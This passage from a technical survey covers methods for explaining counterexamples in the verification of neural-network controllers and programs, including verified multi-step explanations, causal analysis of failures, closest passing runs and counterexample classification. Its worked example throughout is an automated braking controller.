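Bassan and colleagues extend the definition to a run of k steps with states z₁ to z_k and actions a₁ to a_k. A transition relation T(x, a, x′) says which states x′ can follow state x after action a. An explanation is now a list of sets E₁ to E_k, one for each step, such that for all states x₁ to x_k:

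[T(x_t, N(x_t), x_{t+1}) for every t < k, and x_t agrees with z_t on E_t for every t] → N(x_t) = a_t for every t

Holding the listed values at the listed steps therefore forces the whole sequence of actions. The paper compares four ways to compute such a list:

- Unrolling joins k copies of the network into one large network and explains that. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so this becomes very slow.
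- The independent method explains each step separately and ignores the transitions. The result is correct but usually longer than it needs to be.
- The incremental method works through the steps in order and uses the transitions, with only one copy of the network in each query.
- The reverse method collects contrastive examples for single steps, works backwards to see whether earlier steps allow them, and then computes the smallest hitting set.

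The incremental method needs only one copy of the network because it handles the steps in order. It starts with every input fixed at every step, runs the greedy algorithm on step 1, keeps the result and moves on to step 2. When it reaches step t, the values it has kept already force the earlier actions, and every input at later steps is still fixed. If freeing an input at step t changes any action, the action at step t must therefore be the first to change, so the verifier only has to check that one. The earlier actions enter the query as known values, so the query contains T(x₁, a₁, x₂) where unrolling needs T(x₁, N(x₁), x₂), and the network appears only for the current step.

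Suppose the braking controller decides every 0.1 seconds and the car keeps its speed while it isn't braking. At the first step, the method keeps v = 18 and d = 24. The transition relation then fixes the second state at v = 18 and d = 22.2, where the score is −4.2 and the car again does not brake, so the method keeps none of the second step's three inputs. The explanation is ({v, d}, ∅), whereas the independent method would return ({v, d}, {v, d}).

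The experiments used two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. Its network reads 8 inputs (its own position, the target's position and four obstacle readings) and chooses one of four directions. In TurtleBot, a benchmark based on a real robot, the network reads 9 inputs, seven of them distances from a laser scanner, and turns left, turns right or moves forward. Bassan and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each task, with up to 14 steps in GridWorld and up to 8 in TurtleBot. They explained both the full runs and their beginnings, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot, with a time limit of three hours per step. The table gives the average number of values in an explanation, the average run time, and the share of cases solved in time.

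| Goal and method | GridWorld: values | Time | Solved | TurtleBot: values | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, unrolling | 33 | 304 s | 98% | 6 | 1,084 s | 91.2% |
| Minimal, independent | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97.1% |
| Smallest, unrolling | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27.1% |
| Smallest, independent | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
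| Smallest, incremental | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% | 6 | 637 s | 28.8% |
| Smallest, reverse | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

The averages cover only the cases that finished, so they make the methods that solved fewer than a third of the cases look better than they are. The independent method guarantees a minimal or smallest result for each step, but not for the whole run. For controllers of this size, the reverse method seems best, since it solved nearly every case and produced the shortest explanations. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the entire path. These were some of the agent's location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

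Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate the importance of each input without a verifier. They used each tool to select as many values as the verified explanation contained, then checked whether those values forced the actions. The tools often failed even for a single step and did far worse as the runs grew longer. Their output may be reasonable as a first hint, but a safety engineer shouldn't use it to rule out an input.

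The networks in these experiments are very small, with two hidden layers of 8 neurons each for GridWorld and 32 each for TurtleBot. A list of the values that forced the actions also doesn't identify which moment or event in the run caused the failure.

### From explaining the action to explaining the violation

The method just described explains why a network chose its actions, whether or not they broke a requirement. An engineer with a counterexample wants to know why the requirement failed, and the two explanations can differ.

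Another violation in the braking example occurs at v = 18 m/s and d = 32 m. The obstacle is less than two seconds away, so the car must brake, but the score is −14. The greedy algorithm returns {d} as the explanation for "do not brake", because at a gap of 32 m the score is negative at every speed, with a maximum of −2 at 15 m/s. This explains the decision correctly, but it would mislead someone investigating the violation into thinking that speed played no part. Not braking at 32 m is fine at 10 m/s, and is wrong at 18 m/s only because the car would reach the obstacle in less than two seconds.

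The remedy is to preserve the violation, as Ravi and Somenzi do for traces. The definition becomes:

for every x: (xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in E) → x violates the requirement

The verifier now searches the free values for any input that *satisfies* the requirement. In the braking example, it runs two searches, the first for an input where the car brakes (s ≥ 0) and the second for an input where it doesn't have to (d > 2v). The second search doesn't involve the network. With d fixed at 32 and v free, it succeeds at v = 10 m/s, so v has to stay in the explanation. The result is {v, d}.

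Contrasts need similar care. At a gap of 32 m, slowing from 18 to 15 m/s removes the violation only because the obstacle is then more than two seconds away; the car still doesn't brake. To find out what the controller can do correctly, the engineer should search only for contrasts that still satisfy d ≤ 2v. At 24 m, this search returns the contrast at 16.5 m/s. At 32 m, it finds none, so the controller doesn't brake at any speed that requires braking at that distance.

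For a run, the right-hand side of the definition would change from "the network chooses every a_t" to "some state x_t is unsafe". This is harder to compute, because the incremental method can treat earlier actions as known only when its explanation forces them. If the explanation only has to preserve the crash, the car may reach the crash through different actions, and the query must include a copy of the network for every step whose action is not fixed. A compromise that takes less computation is to force the actions first, with the method of Bassan and colleagues, and then add any values needed for the run to end in the unsafe state. With the actions known, the second part depends only on the physics. The resulting explanation is valid, though it may be longer than necessary.

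### Faster and more targeted methods

Running one query per input is practical for three inputs, but an image with 1,000 pixels needs about 1,000 queries, and a single query can run for minutes without an answer. Most recent work tries to reduce the total running time, usually for image classifiers.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) combines several shortcuts in a tool called FaVeX. The tool tries to drop pixels in batches, halves a batch when the proof fails, and goes through the pixels one by one when batches no longer help. It also starts each search for a changed decision where the previous one ended, since that point is probably close to a change. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, these shortcuts made FaVeX up to 16 times faster than earlier algorithms.

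On large networks the verifier often runs out of time, and a pixel that it could not decide about has to stay in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved it can free together without changing the decision
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a change of decision
- unknowns, for which it has found neither a proof nor a change

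FaVeX also leaves the unknown pixels free while it tests the remaining ones, which makes it easier to find a change. On the largest network tested, which has about 230,000 ReLUs, explaining an image of a handwritten digit took 74 minutes on average. The explanations contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactuals. With the usual definition, the verifier ran for about four hours per image and found no counterfactuals. These averages cover only three images, so the exact figures may not mean much, but the difference is large.

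Other methods save time inside the verifier. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues store combinations of ReLU settings that one query has shown to be impossible, and reuse them in later queries that allow fewer inputs. This nearly doubled the speed on another verification task but did little for explanations. On 70 traffic-sign images, it reduced the average explanation from 849 features to 844, although explanations shrank somewhat sooner. De Palma and colleagues saw no benefit from reusing earlier case distinctions on their larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies abstraction and refinement, which model checkers use against spurious counterexamples, to the search for minimal explanations.

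*FAME* (2026) uses abstract interpretation, which computes bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs. Loose bounds can fail to prove that an input is irrelevant, so the explanation may include more inputs than necessary. The paper also measures how far its explanations could be from minimal ones. It produced the first abductive explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small colour photographs.

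One can also choose a network that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. The braking score has this form, with 2v − 6·ReLU(v − 15) for the speed, −d for the gap and zero for the lane offset. Freeing one input changes the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so an engineer can examine each input separately. However, many controllers need interactions between inputs, which such a sum cannot express.

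An abductive explanation guards against every other decision, including harmless ones. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name one dangerous alternative instead, which may be the most interesting change for safety work. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign, even if the second mistake is easier to provoke. The paper's tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards the chosen alternative. It then uses binary search to find the longest run from the top of the ranking that can change by an amount ε without making the alternative win, which takes about ten verifier calls for 1,000 pixels. In this example, the guarantee would be that the network will not prefer the 60 km/h sign even if these pixels change by ε, though it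 could still switch to a third sign.

The same kind of statement can describe a violation if the chosen alternative is the required action. In the braking example, at d = 24, the score stays between −10 and −2 for all speeds from 17 to 19 m/s. The engineer can therefore say that the car would not have braked even if its speed reading had been off by 1 m/s, which rules out a small measurement error as the cause. A controller with only two actions has just one alternative, so targeting helps more when there are many, as with an aircraft advisory system that can recommend several different turns.

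### Long, unrealistic and competing explanations

The image results suggest an objection that explanations grow with the number of inputs until nobody can use them. On small colour photographs, explanations for the largest network of De Palma and colleagues needed 733 of 1,024 pixels, a list that is almost useless to an engineer. The remaining pixels could each change by at most 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and a larger range would make it even harder to drop pixels from the explanation.

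The usual reply is to show only part of the answer. In one of the handwritten digits, the counterfactual pixels cover a small area and show a recognisable way to turn it into another digit. As in the braking example, the contrast is more useful than the explanation. Showing only the counterfactuals probably helps for simple drawings, but on the photographs they still averaged 467 pixels. The objection is much weaker for controllers with named inputs, because the explanation of a single decision cannot contain more inputs than the network reads, which is 8 in GridWorld and 9 in TurtleBot. The smallest explanations for whole GridWorld runs averaged 7 values. With so few inputs, the more common problem is that the explanation is short but obvious, as with {v, d}.

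Another objection is that "whatever the other inputs do" covers combinations of values that never occur in reality, so an explanation may include inputs that don't matter in practice. Suppose the car has two gap sensors, d₁ and d₂, and the score uses their average. Both read 24 m, and the speed v is 18 m/s. If d₁ stays at 24 m and d₂ is free from 0 to 60 m, d₂ can fall to 12 m, which lowers the average to 18 m and makes the car brake. The explanation must therefore include v and both sensors. But two working sensors never differ by 12 m. If the query includes the condition that they differ by at most 2 m, the average cannot fall below 23 m, the car never brakes, and {v, d₁} is enough.

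Conditions like this are the standard reply, but the methods differ in how tightly they restrict the free inputs. Elsaleh and colleagues let free inputs take any value. De Palma and colleagues keep them close to their values in the original image, which excludes extreme combinations but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are possible. Bassan and colleagues use the transition relation to discard any contrastive example that the earlier steps rule out. They call these examples spurious, too.

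Every added condition is also an assumption. The two sensors disagree by 12 m when one of them is faulty, and a failure mode and effects analysis is supposed to cover sensor faults. It therefore seems best to compute the explanation both with and without the condition. In this case, comparing the two would show that a faulty second sensor could change the braking decision.

The sensor example also has two minimal explanations, {v, d₁} and {v, d₂}, and nothing in the definition favours either. Shen and colleagues describe the simplest such case, an AND gate with two inputs whose output should always be 1. If both inputs are 0, either one is enough to explain the failure. The order in which an algorithm tries the inputs determines which explanation the engineer sees. An engineer who sees only {v, d₁} could conclude that the second gap sensor played no part in the failure. The order can also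 greatly change an explanation's length. For one small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 737 features with one order and 352 with another.

Both of these explanations have two inputs, so asking for the smallest one doesn't choose between them. Ravi and Somenzi let the user weight each variable in the first stage of their reduction, so that the result favours the variables the user cares about. This is sensible when an engineer has a reason to prefer some inputs, such as those the design team can change. The duality gives a more neutral test, because an input belongs to every minimal explanation exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. The verifier can check this with one query per input. In the sensor example, only the speed passes. The two gap readings together form a contrastive example, because the car brakes if both fall. It would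 be fair to tell the engineer that the speed mattered in any case, and that the gap mattered too but either sensor is enough to account for it.

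## Finding which moment and which event caused the failure

An explanation such as {v, d} identifies the inputs that forced one decision, but a crash usually follows several decisions. Suppose the car in the braking example approaches a stationary obstacle at 18 m/s from 60 m away. Its controller makes one decision a second, and the car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 18²/(2 · 8) = 20.25 m to stop.

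| Time | Gap | Score | Decision | Does the two-second rule require braking? | Would braking from here on have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | −42 | do not brake | no | yes |
| 1 s | 42 m | −24 | do not brake | no | yes |
| 2 s | 24 m | −6 | do not brake | yes | yes |
| 3 s | 6 m | 12 | brake | yes | no |

The car finally brakes at 6 m and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

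Under the simplest test, the counterfactual one, an event caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without it. By this test the crash has three causes, since the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking at 60, 42 or 24 m. This is true but not very helpful, because an engineer who investigates the decision at 60 m will find nothing wrong with it. The obstacle is still more than three seconds away at that point.

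### The closest passing run

Comparing the failing run with the most similar passing run can narrow down the causes. *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, by Groce, Chaki and colleagues, applies this method to C programs. The philosopher David Lewis analysed causes by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and the paper replaces possible worlds with runs of the program. A failure e depends on an event c in a run a if some run with neither c nor e is closer to a than every run that lacks c but still has e. The distance d(a, b) between two runs is the number of program values in which they differ.

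The method has four steps:

1. A model checker turns the program into a formula whose solutions are runs, and finds a run that violates the requirement.
2. For each value in that run, the tool adds a variable that equals 1 if another run has a different value there, and 0 otherwise.
3. A solver searches for a run that meets the requirement and has the smallest possible sum of these variables.
4. A second search, called slicing, drops every difference that the requirement does not need in order to hold.

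Their small example is a program that finds the smallest and largest of three numbers. It has one faulty line, which stores the second number as the *largest* when that number is smaller than the smallest so far. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program reports a smallest number of 1 and a largest of 0. The closest passing run has the inputs 1, 1 and 1 and differs in five values. Slicing keeps three of them: the second input, the test that led into the faulty line, and the final value of "largest".

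In *Understanding Counterexamples with explain*, Groce, Kroening and Lerda debug a harder case, a program that gives pilots collision-avoidance advice. Its failing run has 112 states. The violated requirement has the form "if P, then not Q", and the closest passing run made P false, which doesn't explain why Q was true. The contrasts in the braking example needed the condition d ≤ 2v for the same reason. After the user added the assumption that P holds, the tool highlighted five lines. The first compared a separation of 500 with a threshold of 500 using > when it should have used ≥. After this fix, the model checker found no more violations.

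Groce and colleagues scored the explanations for five faulty versions of this program. The score is the share of the code that a reader could skip when searching outwards from the reported lines, assuming the reader recognised a faulty line on sight. The raw counterexamples averaged 0.42, and two methods based on test runs averaged 0.31 and 0.48. The closest passing runs reached 0.91 after slicing and, for four of the five versions, added assumptions. In one of those four, the collision-avoidance system was off in the closest passing run, and only someone who knew the system could tell that this comparison was pointless.

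Without the assumptions, slicing lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.18, because the faulty line had been in those four reports only by accident. An almost empty slice is therefore a useful warning that the passing run is a poor comparison. Searching directly for the run with the smallest slice also worked badly, averaging 0.55 even when the best results counted. The shortest explanation was often short because the two runs were largely unrelated.

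The method also reduced a counterexample of more than 450 lines, from the kernel of a real-time operating system, to a four-line explanation. But these results concern finding a faulty line of code, which a neural network doesn't have. In the braking trace, the method can at most identify which decision to investigate. The table shows what happens if the car brakes for one second at a given gap and the controller then makes the later decisions itself. It counts the speeds, gaps and decisions that change, up to the fourth decision. Each of the three braking changes prevents the crash.

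| Changed decision | What else changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| brake at 60 m | speed and gap three times, and the last decision | 8 |
| brake at 42 m | speed and gap twice | 5 |
| brake at 24 m | speed and gap once | 3 |

The closest passing run brakes at 24 m, which is also where the car first breaks the two-second rule, but only by coincidence. The count tends to be lower for later changes because they leave less of the run to alter. If the car decided twice a second, the gaps would be 60, 51, 42, 33, 24 and 15 m. The rule would then first require braking at 33 m, but the closest passing run would still brake at 24 m. That run shows the engineer the last chance to prevent the crash, which may not be the first mistake.

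### Marking the values that broke the requirement

In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues identify which values in the trace made the formula false, without using the model. Their definition of a cause comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who developed it to handle cases that the simple counterfactual test gets wrong.

Suppose a car near an obstacle must both brake and sound a warning, and it does neither. Correcting either omission alone still leaves the requirement violated, so neither is a cause by the simple test. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows other values to be changed first, as long as the failure remains. If the warning is changed to sound, the requirement still fails, but braking would now satisfy it, so the missing braking is a cause. The missing warning is a cause for the same reason.

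For a trace, Beer and colleagues treat each variable v in each state s as a pair ⟨s, v⟩ that is either true or false. A pair is *critical* if switching its value stops the trace from violating the formula. It is a *cause* if there is a set A of other pairs such that

- the formula still fails after the values in A are switched, and
- ⟨s, v⟩ is then critical.

Only values that count against the formula can be causes or belong to A, and the definition considers only the first failure in the trace. Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The tool therefore uses an approximation that works through the formula piece by piece. For "always p", it goes to the first state where p fails. For "p and q", it checks whichever parts fail. For "p or q", it checks both, since both must have failed. When it reaches a single variable with the wrong value, it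 marks that variable with a red dot. For some formulas with nested time conditions, it adds an extra dot.

In the braking trace, let "close" mean that the gap is at most 2v. The two-second rule is then

G (close → brake).

| | 60 m | 42 m | 24 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | false | false | **true** | true |
| brake | false | false | **false** | true |

The formula first fails at 24 m, and the dots mark the two values in bold. With two decisions a second, the first mistake would occur at 33 m, and the dots would move there.

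The dots have been part of IBM's verification platform RuleBase PE for years. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes the platform's typical user as someone who checks a hardware design that someone else wrote. The user needs to see when the formula failed and which of its conditions was responsible, then sends the trace with its dots to the designer. Computing the dots is usually fast. A trace of 5,000 steps took under 2 seconds for one formula and 20 seconds for another, although a more complicated formula took 70 seconds on 1,000 steps. The developers base their claim that the dots substantially speed up understanding on their own experience and users' comments, not on a measurement.

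How informative the dots are depends on the requirement. If the requirement is only that the car must never crash, the single dot falls on the crash. With a three-second rule, the dot would fall at 42 m instead. Even with a well-chosen rule, a wrong decision may not have caused the accident. If an obstacle falls off a truck 19 m ahead of the car and the car does not brake, the score is −1, so the car has broken the rule, but it could not have stopped within 19 m even if it had braked.

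A controller that follows the two-second rule can also crash if its decisions fall at 55, 37 and 19 m. At 37 m the rule does not yet require braking, and at 19 m it is too late. No value in the trace breaks the rule, so the engineer should suspect the rule or the long interval between decisions instead of the network. It therefore seems best to use both tests, first marking where the requirement failed and then using simulation to check whether the right decision there would have prevented the accident.

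The simulation also needs a sensible definition of the accident. In the falling-obstacle case, braking at 19 m would have reduced the impact speed from about 17.5 to 4.5 m/s. The wrong decision therefore caused the failure if only impacts above 10 m/s count, but made no difference if any contact counts. A definition that includes impact speed is probably more useful for hazard analysis.

### Combinations and orders of events

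A single trace cannot show whether an accident has several distinct causes. In *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012) compare all the runs of a model. They object that the approach of Beer and colleagues can give an obvious answer. For a collision at a railway crossing, it would mark the values "car on crossing" and "train on crossing" without explaining how both got there.

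Causality checking works with events instead. A sequence of events counts as a cause if it meets four conditions:

- Some failing run contains these events in this order.
- Some passing run does not.
- Adding other events to the sequence never prevents the failure. If an added event does prevent it, the *absence* of that event becomes part of the cause.
- No smaller set of events meets the other conditions.

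A separate check looks for failing runs with the same events in a different order, and drops any ordering that makes no difference.

In one failing run at the crossing, a train approaches, a car approaches, the gate fails, the car enters, and then the train enters. If the car leaves before the train enters, there is no collision, so the tool adds "the car does not leave" to the cause. The order in which the train and the car approach does not matter. The model has 47 failing runs, which the tool reduces to two causes. An engineer who looked only for broken components would miss the second cause, in which the gate works but closes when the car is already on the crossing, and the car cannot get off before the train arrives.

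To find these causes, the tool sorts the runs by length while the model checker explores the model. A failing run becomes a candidate if every run formed by removing events from it passes. The tool also keeps longer runs in which an additional event turned a failure into a pass, since these show which events had to be absent for the failure to occur.

In an industrial airbag model, the hazard was the airbag firing without a crash. The tool reduced 20,300 failing runs to five combinations, which it drew as a fault tree. One was a single short circuit. Another was two stuck components, which fire the airbag only if they get stuck in a particular order. Model checking alone took about 1 second and 26 MB of memory, whereas the full causality check took 195 seconds and 3.5 GB.

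The order of events also matters in the braking example. In both the crash and the run that brakes at 24 m and stops safely, the car brakes and the gap falls below 20.25 m, the car's stopping distance. The only difference is that the crashing car brakes after the gap falls below that distance. The cause is then that the car had not braked by that point. This combines the three decisions from the counterfactual test into one omission, which an engineer can use in a hazard analysis much more easily than a list of moments.

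However, somebody had to choose 20.25 m as an event before the method could find this. The method also depends on listing the runs of a finite model, and a car with continuous speeds and gaps has infinitely many runs. An engineer could divide the values into ranges, but a cause found in such an abstract model may be spurious for the same reason a trace may be.

### Explaining crashes of neural-controlled cars

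Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed 116 publications on counterexample explanation and noted a lack of work on probabilistic and real-time systems. Causal methods have only recently been applied to neural controllers. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues present what they describe as the first use of Halpern and Pearl's framework to explain failures of such controllers. They test it on a simulated car that must reach the end of a curved track without hitting round obstacles. A neural network reads images from a laser scanner and sets the car's acceleration and steering.

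The method explains a crash in terms of obstacles rather than moments. After a crash, it removes some of the obstacles and runs the simulation again with the same controller. An explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does if any one of them is removed. The set can include an obstacle the car never touched, if avoiding it put the car on course for the next one. The method doesn't use the network's internals, so the network's size affects only how long a simulation takes.

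Earlier work used the framework to explain image classifiers, where a tool can black out any pixel. In a driving scene, however, the track cannot be removed, and the obstacles' positions are defined only relative to it. Removing an obstacle can also make the car hit a different one, so the method checks whether the *same* crash happens again, not just whether the car crashes.

Ten obstacles have 1,024 subsets, and testing each subset takes a simulation. Elimelech and colleagues give an exhaustive algorithm that always finds an optimal explanation and a faster one that sometimes misses it. The faster algorithm first tries obstacles with a high *degree of responsibility*. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set that includes the obstacle and whose removal prevents the crash, counting only sets in which every member is needed. An obstacle whose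 removal alone prevents the crash has a responsibility of 1, and two obstacles that must both be removed have 1/2 each.

The degree of responsibility cannot rank the decisions in the braking trace. Changing any one of the first three would prevent the failure by itself, so each has a responsibility of 1.

Removing an obstacle is also a crude change, since moving it by half a metre might have been enough to prevent the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can shift obstacles as well as remove them. Each obstacle has two coordinates between 0 and 1, one across the track and one along it. A distance-weighted version of responsibility accounts for how large a change prevents the crash, whereas the earlier on-or-off version only counted the variables that change. In tests on several environments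 from two driving simulators, the distance-weighted version guided the search for explanations better. This makes explanations easier to find, but it doesn't show whether engineers learn more from them.

Weighting by distance does separate the three braking decisions, but unexpectedly, it would assign the most responsibility to the one at 60 m. If the car could brake at any constant strength, it would need only 2.7 m/s² from 60 m, about 3.9 from 42 m and 6.75 from 24 m, so the earliest decision requires the smallest change. Counting changed values favoured the decision at 24 m. The physics is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the two methods measure change differently.

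### Choosing a distance

Groce and colleagues count how many values differ between two runs. This suits programs, where the size of an error often does not matter, but it works badly for continuous systems because it treats a change in speed from 18 m/s to 17.99 m/s the same as a change from 18 m/s to 5 m/s. A distance that accounts for the size of each change has to weight different units against each other, and the choice of weights can alter the explanation.

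To see this, keep the braking controller as it is and change only the starting state of 18 m/s and 60 m. Changing the gap alone never helps: at 18 m/s the car brakes only once the gap is 18 m or less, and it needs 20.25 m. Two starting states from which the car does stop in time are:

- 15.1 m/s from 60 m, a change of 2.9 m/s
- 17.5 m/s from 55 m, a change of 0.5 m/s and 5 m

If an engineer adds up the raw changes, the slower car is closer to the original, at 2.9 against 5.5. If they first divide each change by the range of its input (20 m/s or 60 m), the car that starts at 55 m is closer, at 10.8% against 14.5%. The first comparison suggests that the car was too fast, and the second that it mostly started at the wrong distance.

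The choice of weights also affects what counts as a cause. Under the older definition, speed and gap together are not a cause of the crash, because changing the speed alone is enough to prevent it. Yaacov and colleagues instead rule out a set of variables only if some of its members can prevent the failure with a *smaller* change. When the engineer divides by the ranges, changing both inputs is the smaller change, so speed and gap together do count as a cause. That seems reasonable for continuous inputs, but because the result depends on the weights, an engineer should be told what they are, and ideally whether other plausible weights give the same explanation.

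A passing run can be misleading even when it is close to the failing run. The car that starts at 55 m and 17.5 m/s makes its decisions at 55, 37.5 and 20 m. At 20 m its score is exactly 0, so it brakes and stops with less than a metre to spare. A car starting at 56 m would not brake until 3.5 m, and one starting at 54 m would brake slightly too late, so both crash. The closest passing run is a lucky exception and doesn't show that starting nearer to the obstacle is safer. One safeguard is to accept a passing run only if small variations of it also pass, which a closed-loop verifier can sometimes prove.

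There may not be a closest passing run. From 60 m, the car stops in time at speeds up to about 15.19 m/s, where it comes to rest exactly at the obstacle. If touching the obstacle counts as a crash, there is no highest safe speed, so a tool has to stop searching at some tolerance. The accuracy of the speed sensor would be a sensible choice, because smaller differences have no practical meaning for the engineer.

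*Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*, by Chaki, Groce and Strichman, avoids part of the problem by describing runs with conditions on the values instead of the values themselves. A change then counts as a difference only if it makes a condition true or false. For the braking car, a useful condition would be "the gap is at most 2v". A change from 37 to 35 m at 18 m/s would count as a difference, but a change from 24 to 23.9 m would not. The engineer has to choose conditions that matter, and the method misses any difference that doesn't affect whether one of them is true.

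### Changes that spread through the run

An early change alters everything after it, including the network's inputs. If the car brakes for one second at 60 m, it slows to 10 m/s, and the gap at the fourth decision is 26 m instead of 6 m. With the larger gap, the controller doesn't brake at that decision, as it did in the original run. A value-by-value comparison would therefore show the crashing car braking when the safe car didn't, which could easily confuse an engineer.

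Replaying the recorded decisions instead of rerunning the controller removes this difference, but the recording soon runs out. After four seconds the car is moving at 2 m/s with 20 m to go, and the original run does not determine what it does next. Elimelech and colleagues run the actual controller in the changed scene, which seems better for finding out what this car would have done. The explanation can then report the changed decision and the outcome, and leave out the intermediate speeds and gaps. Slicing will not remove those values automatically, because in a physical system most of them are on the causal path to the crash.

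Chance makes the comparison even harder because the same decision can lead to different outcomes on a real road, so whether a different decision would have prevented the crash may have no yes-or-no answer. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) compares probabilities instead. The cause and effect must both occur in a run that has some chance of happening, and the effect must be less likely in every alternative where the cause is absent and the surrounding circumstances are the same. The method uses a solver to search an abstract model. Abstraction can introduce spurious causes, but any cause this method finds is also a cause in the original system.

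Suppose the road allows braking at 8 m/s² with 70% probability and at only 5 m/s² otherwise. The stopping distance from 18 m/s is then either 20.25 or 32.4 m. If the car starts braking at 24 m and keeps braking, the probability of a crash falls from 100% to 30%. If it starts at 42 m, the probability falls to zero. Not braking at 24 m is still a cause of the crash, but the last moment when the car could certainly have stopped is now a second earlier, at 42 m. The two-second rule did not yet require it to brake then.

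## Describing many counterexamples at once

The explanations so far start from one failing input or run, such as the missed braking at 18 m/s and 24 m. A hazard analysis needs the conditions under which the failure recurs, which a longer list of counterexamples doesn't supply. The method of Teuber and colleagues can list every region where a network fails, which helps with retraining or building a fallback controller, but the list can run to thousands of entries. An engineer needs a short description, which may include situations the controller handles correctly or leave out some where it fails.

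### Classes of failing traces

Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021), in *Counterexample Classification*, address this problem in model checking. In their introductory example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while Eve listens. Eve can read any unencrypted message, and she learns the key as soon as she has seen one encrypted message. The requirement is that she never reads a secret. The model has infinitely many failing traces, because Alice and Bob can exchange any number of harmless messages before the violation. Two conditions describe all of them:

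- Someone sends a secret message unencrypted.
- Someone sends a secret message encrypted, after an earlier encrypted message.

Formally, each condition is a trace constraint, which requires specific facts to hold at positions in the trace in a given order. The second condition requires positions i < j such that Eve has the key at i and someone sends an encrypted secret at j.

The user supplies the predicates from which the tool may build such constraints, for example "equals" and "earlier than". The tool then works in a loop:

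1. The model checker looks for a failing trace that no existing class covers.
2. The tool collects every fact about this trace that the predicates can express, and joins them with "and".
3. The model checker looks for a *passing* trace with the same facts. If it finds one, the predicates cannot separate failures from correct behaviour, and the tool stops without a result.
4. Otherwise, the tool drops the facts that the violation does not depend on, which makes the class larger, and returns to step 1.

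Once step 1 finds nothing, the classes cover every failure, and step 3 has ensured that they contain only failures. Finally, the tool removes any class whose traces all belong to other classes.

Vick and colleagues tested this on two variants of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties communicate privately over an insecure network. They counted 270,000 counterexamples before their program ran out of memory. The tool reduced these to two classes with general predicates, or three with an additional predicate for a known type of attack. For one variant, this took 8 seconds for runs of up to 10 steps and 11 minutes for runs of up to 100.

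The smallest set of classes was less informative than a larger one. One of the two general classes contains the traces in which Alice sends a message and Eve later knows the secret key. Eve knowing the key is the violation itself, so this class explains little. The third class describes a replay attack, in which Eve resends a message she has overheard. The general classes already cover its traces, but it is the only class that describes what Eve does. To get it, the user had to know about replay attacks and define them in advance.

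Choosing the predicates would be a bigger obstacle for the braking controller. Suppose an engineer supplies "the closing speed is above 15 m/s" and "the car must brake". Both predicates are true at 16 m/s and 20 m, where the car brakes correctly, so the tool would stop at step 3. It would succeed with the predicate d > 90 − 4v, but an engineer would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the formula for the score.

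### Adding up the probabilities of similar runs

Probabilistic model checkers verify requirements such as "the system reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.5". A single run usually cannot violate such a requirement, so the counterexample is a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) shows that ranking these runs one by one can mislead.

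In their example, the system goes left with a probability of 0.4 or right with a probability of 0.6. On either side it stays in a loop for a while and then reaches a bad state. The loop on the left is usually short, so a few left-hand runs account for most of the 0.4. The loop on the right is usually long, so the 0.6 is spread over many runs, and the most probable of these has a probability of only 0.006. The six most probable runs therefore all go left. A designer who reads the list from the top would repair the left side, and the system would still fail with a probability of at least 0.6.

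Andrés and colleagues group runs that differ only in how they move around inside loops. They collapse each set of states that can all reach one another, replacing the loop with a single step. Each path through the simplified model then stands for a group of original runs and has the same probability as the group. The example has two groups, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the more important one now comes first. The paper also lists what makes groups useful for debugging. Runs in the same group should provide similar information, and different groups should provide different information. More probable groups should show where errors are more likely. Each group's probability should be close to the bound, and there should be finitely many groups.

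An engineer can enter a group of counterexamples and its probability in a fault tree. However, this grouping relies on a finite model with loops, so a controller with continuous inputs needs another way to group failures.

### Precision and coverage in the braking example

The braking controller makes mistakes only above 15 m/s, where its score is 90 − 4v − d. It fails when

90 − 4v < d ≤ 2v.

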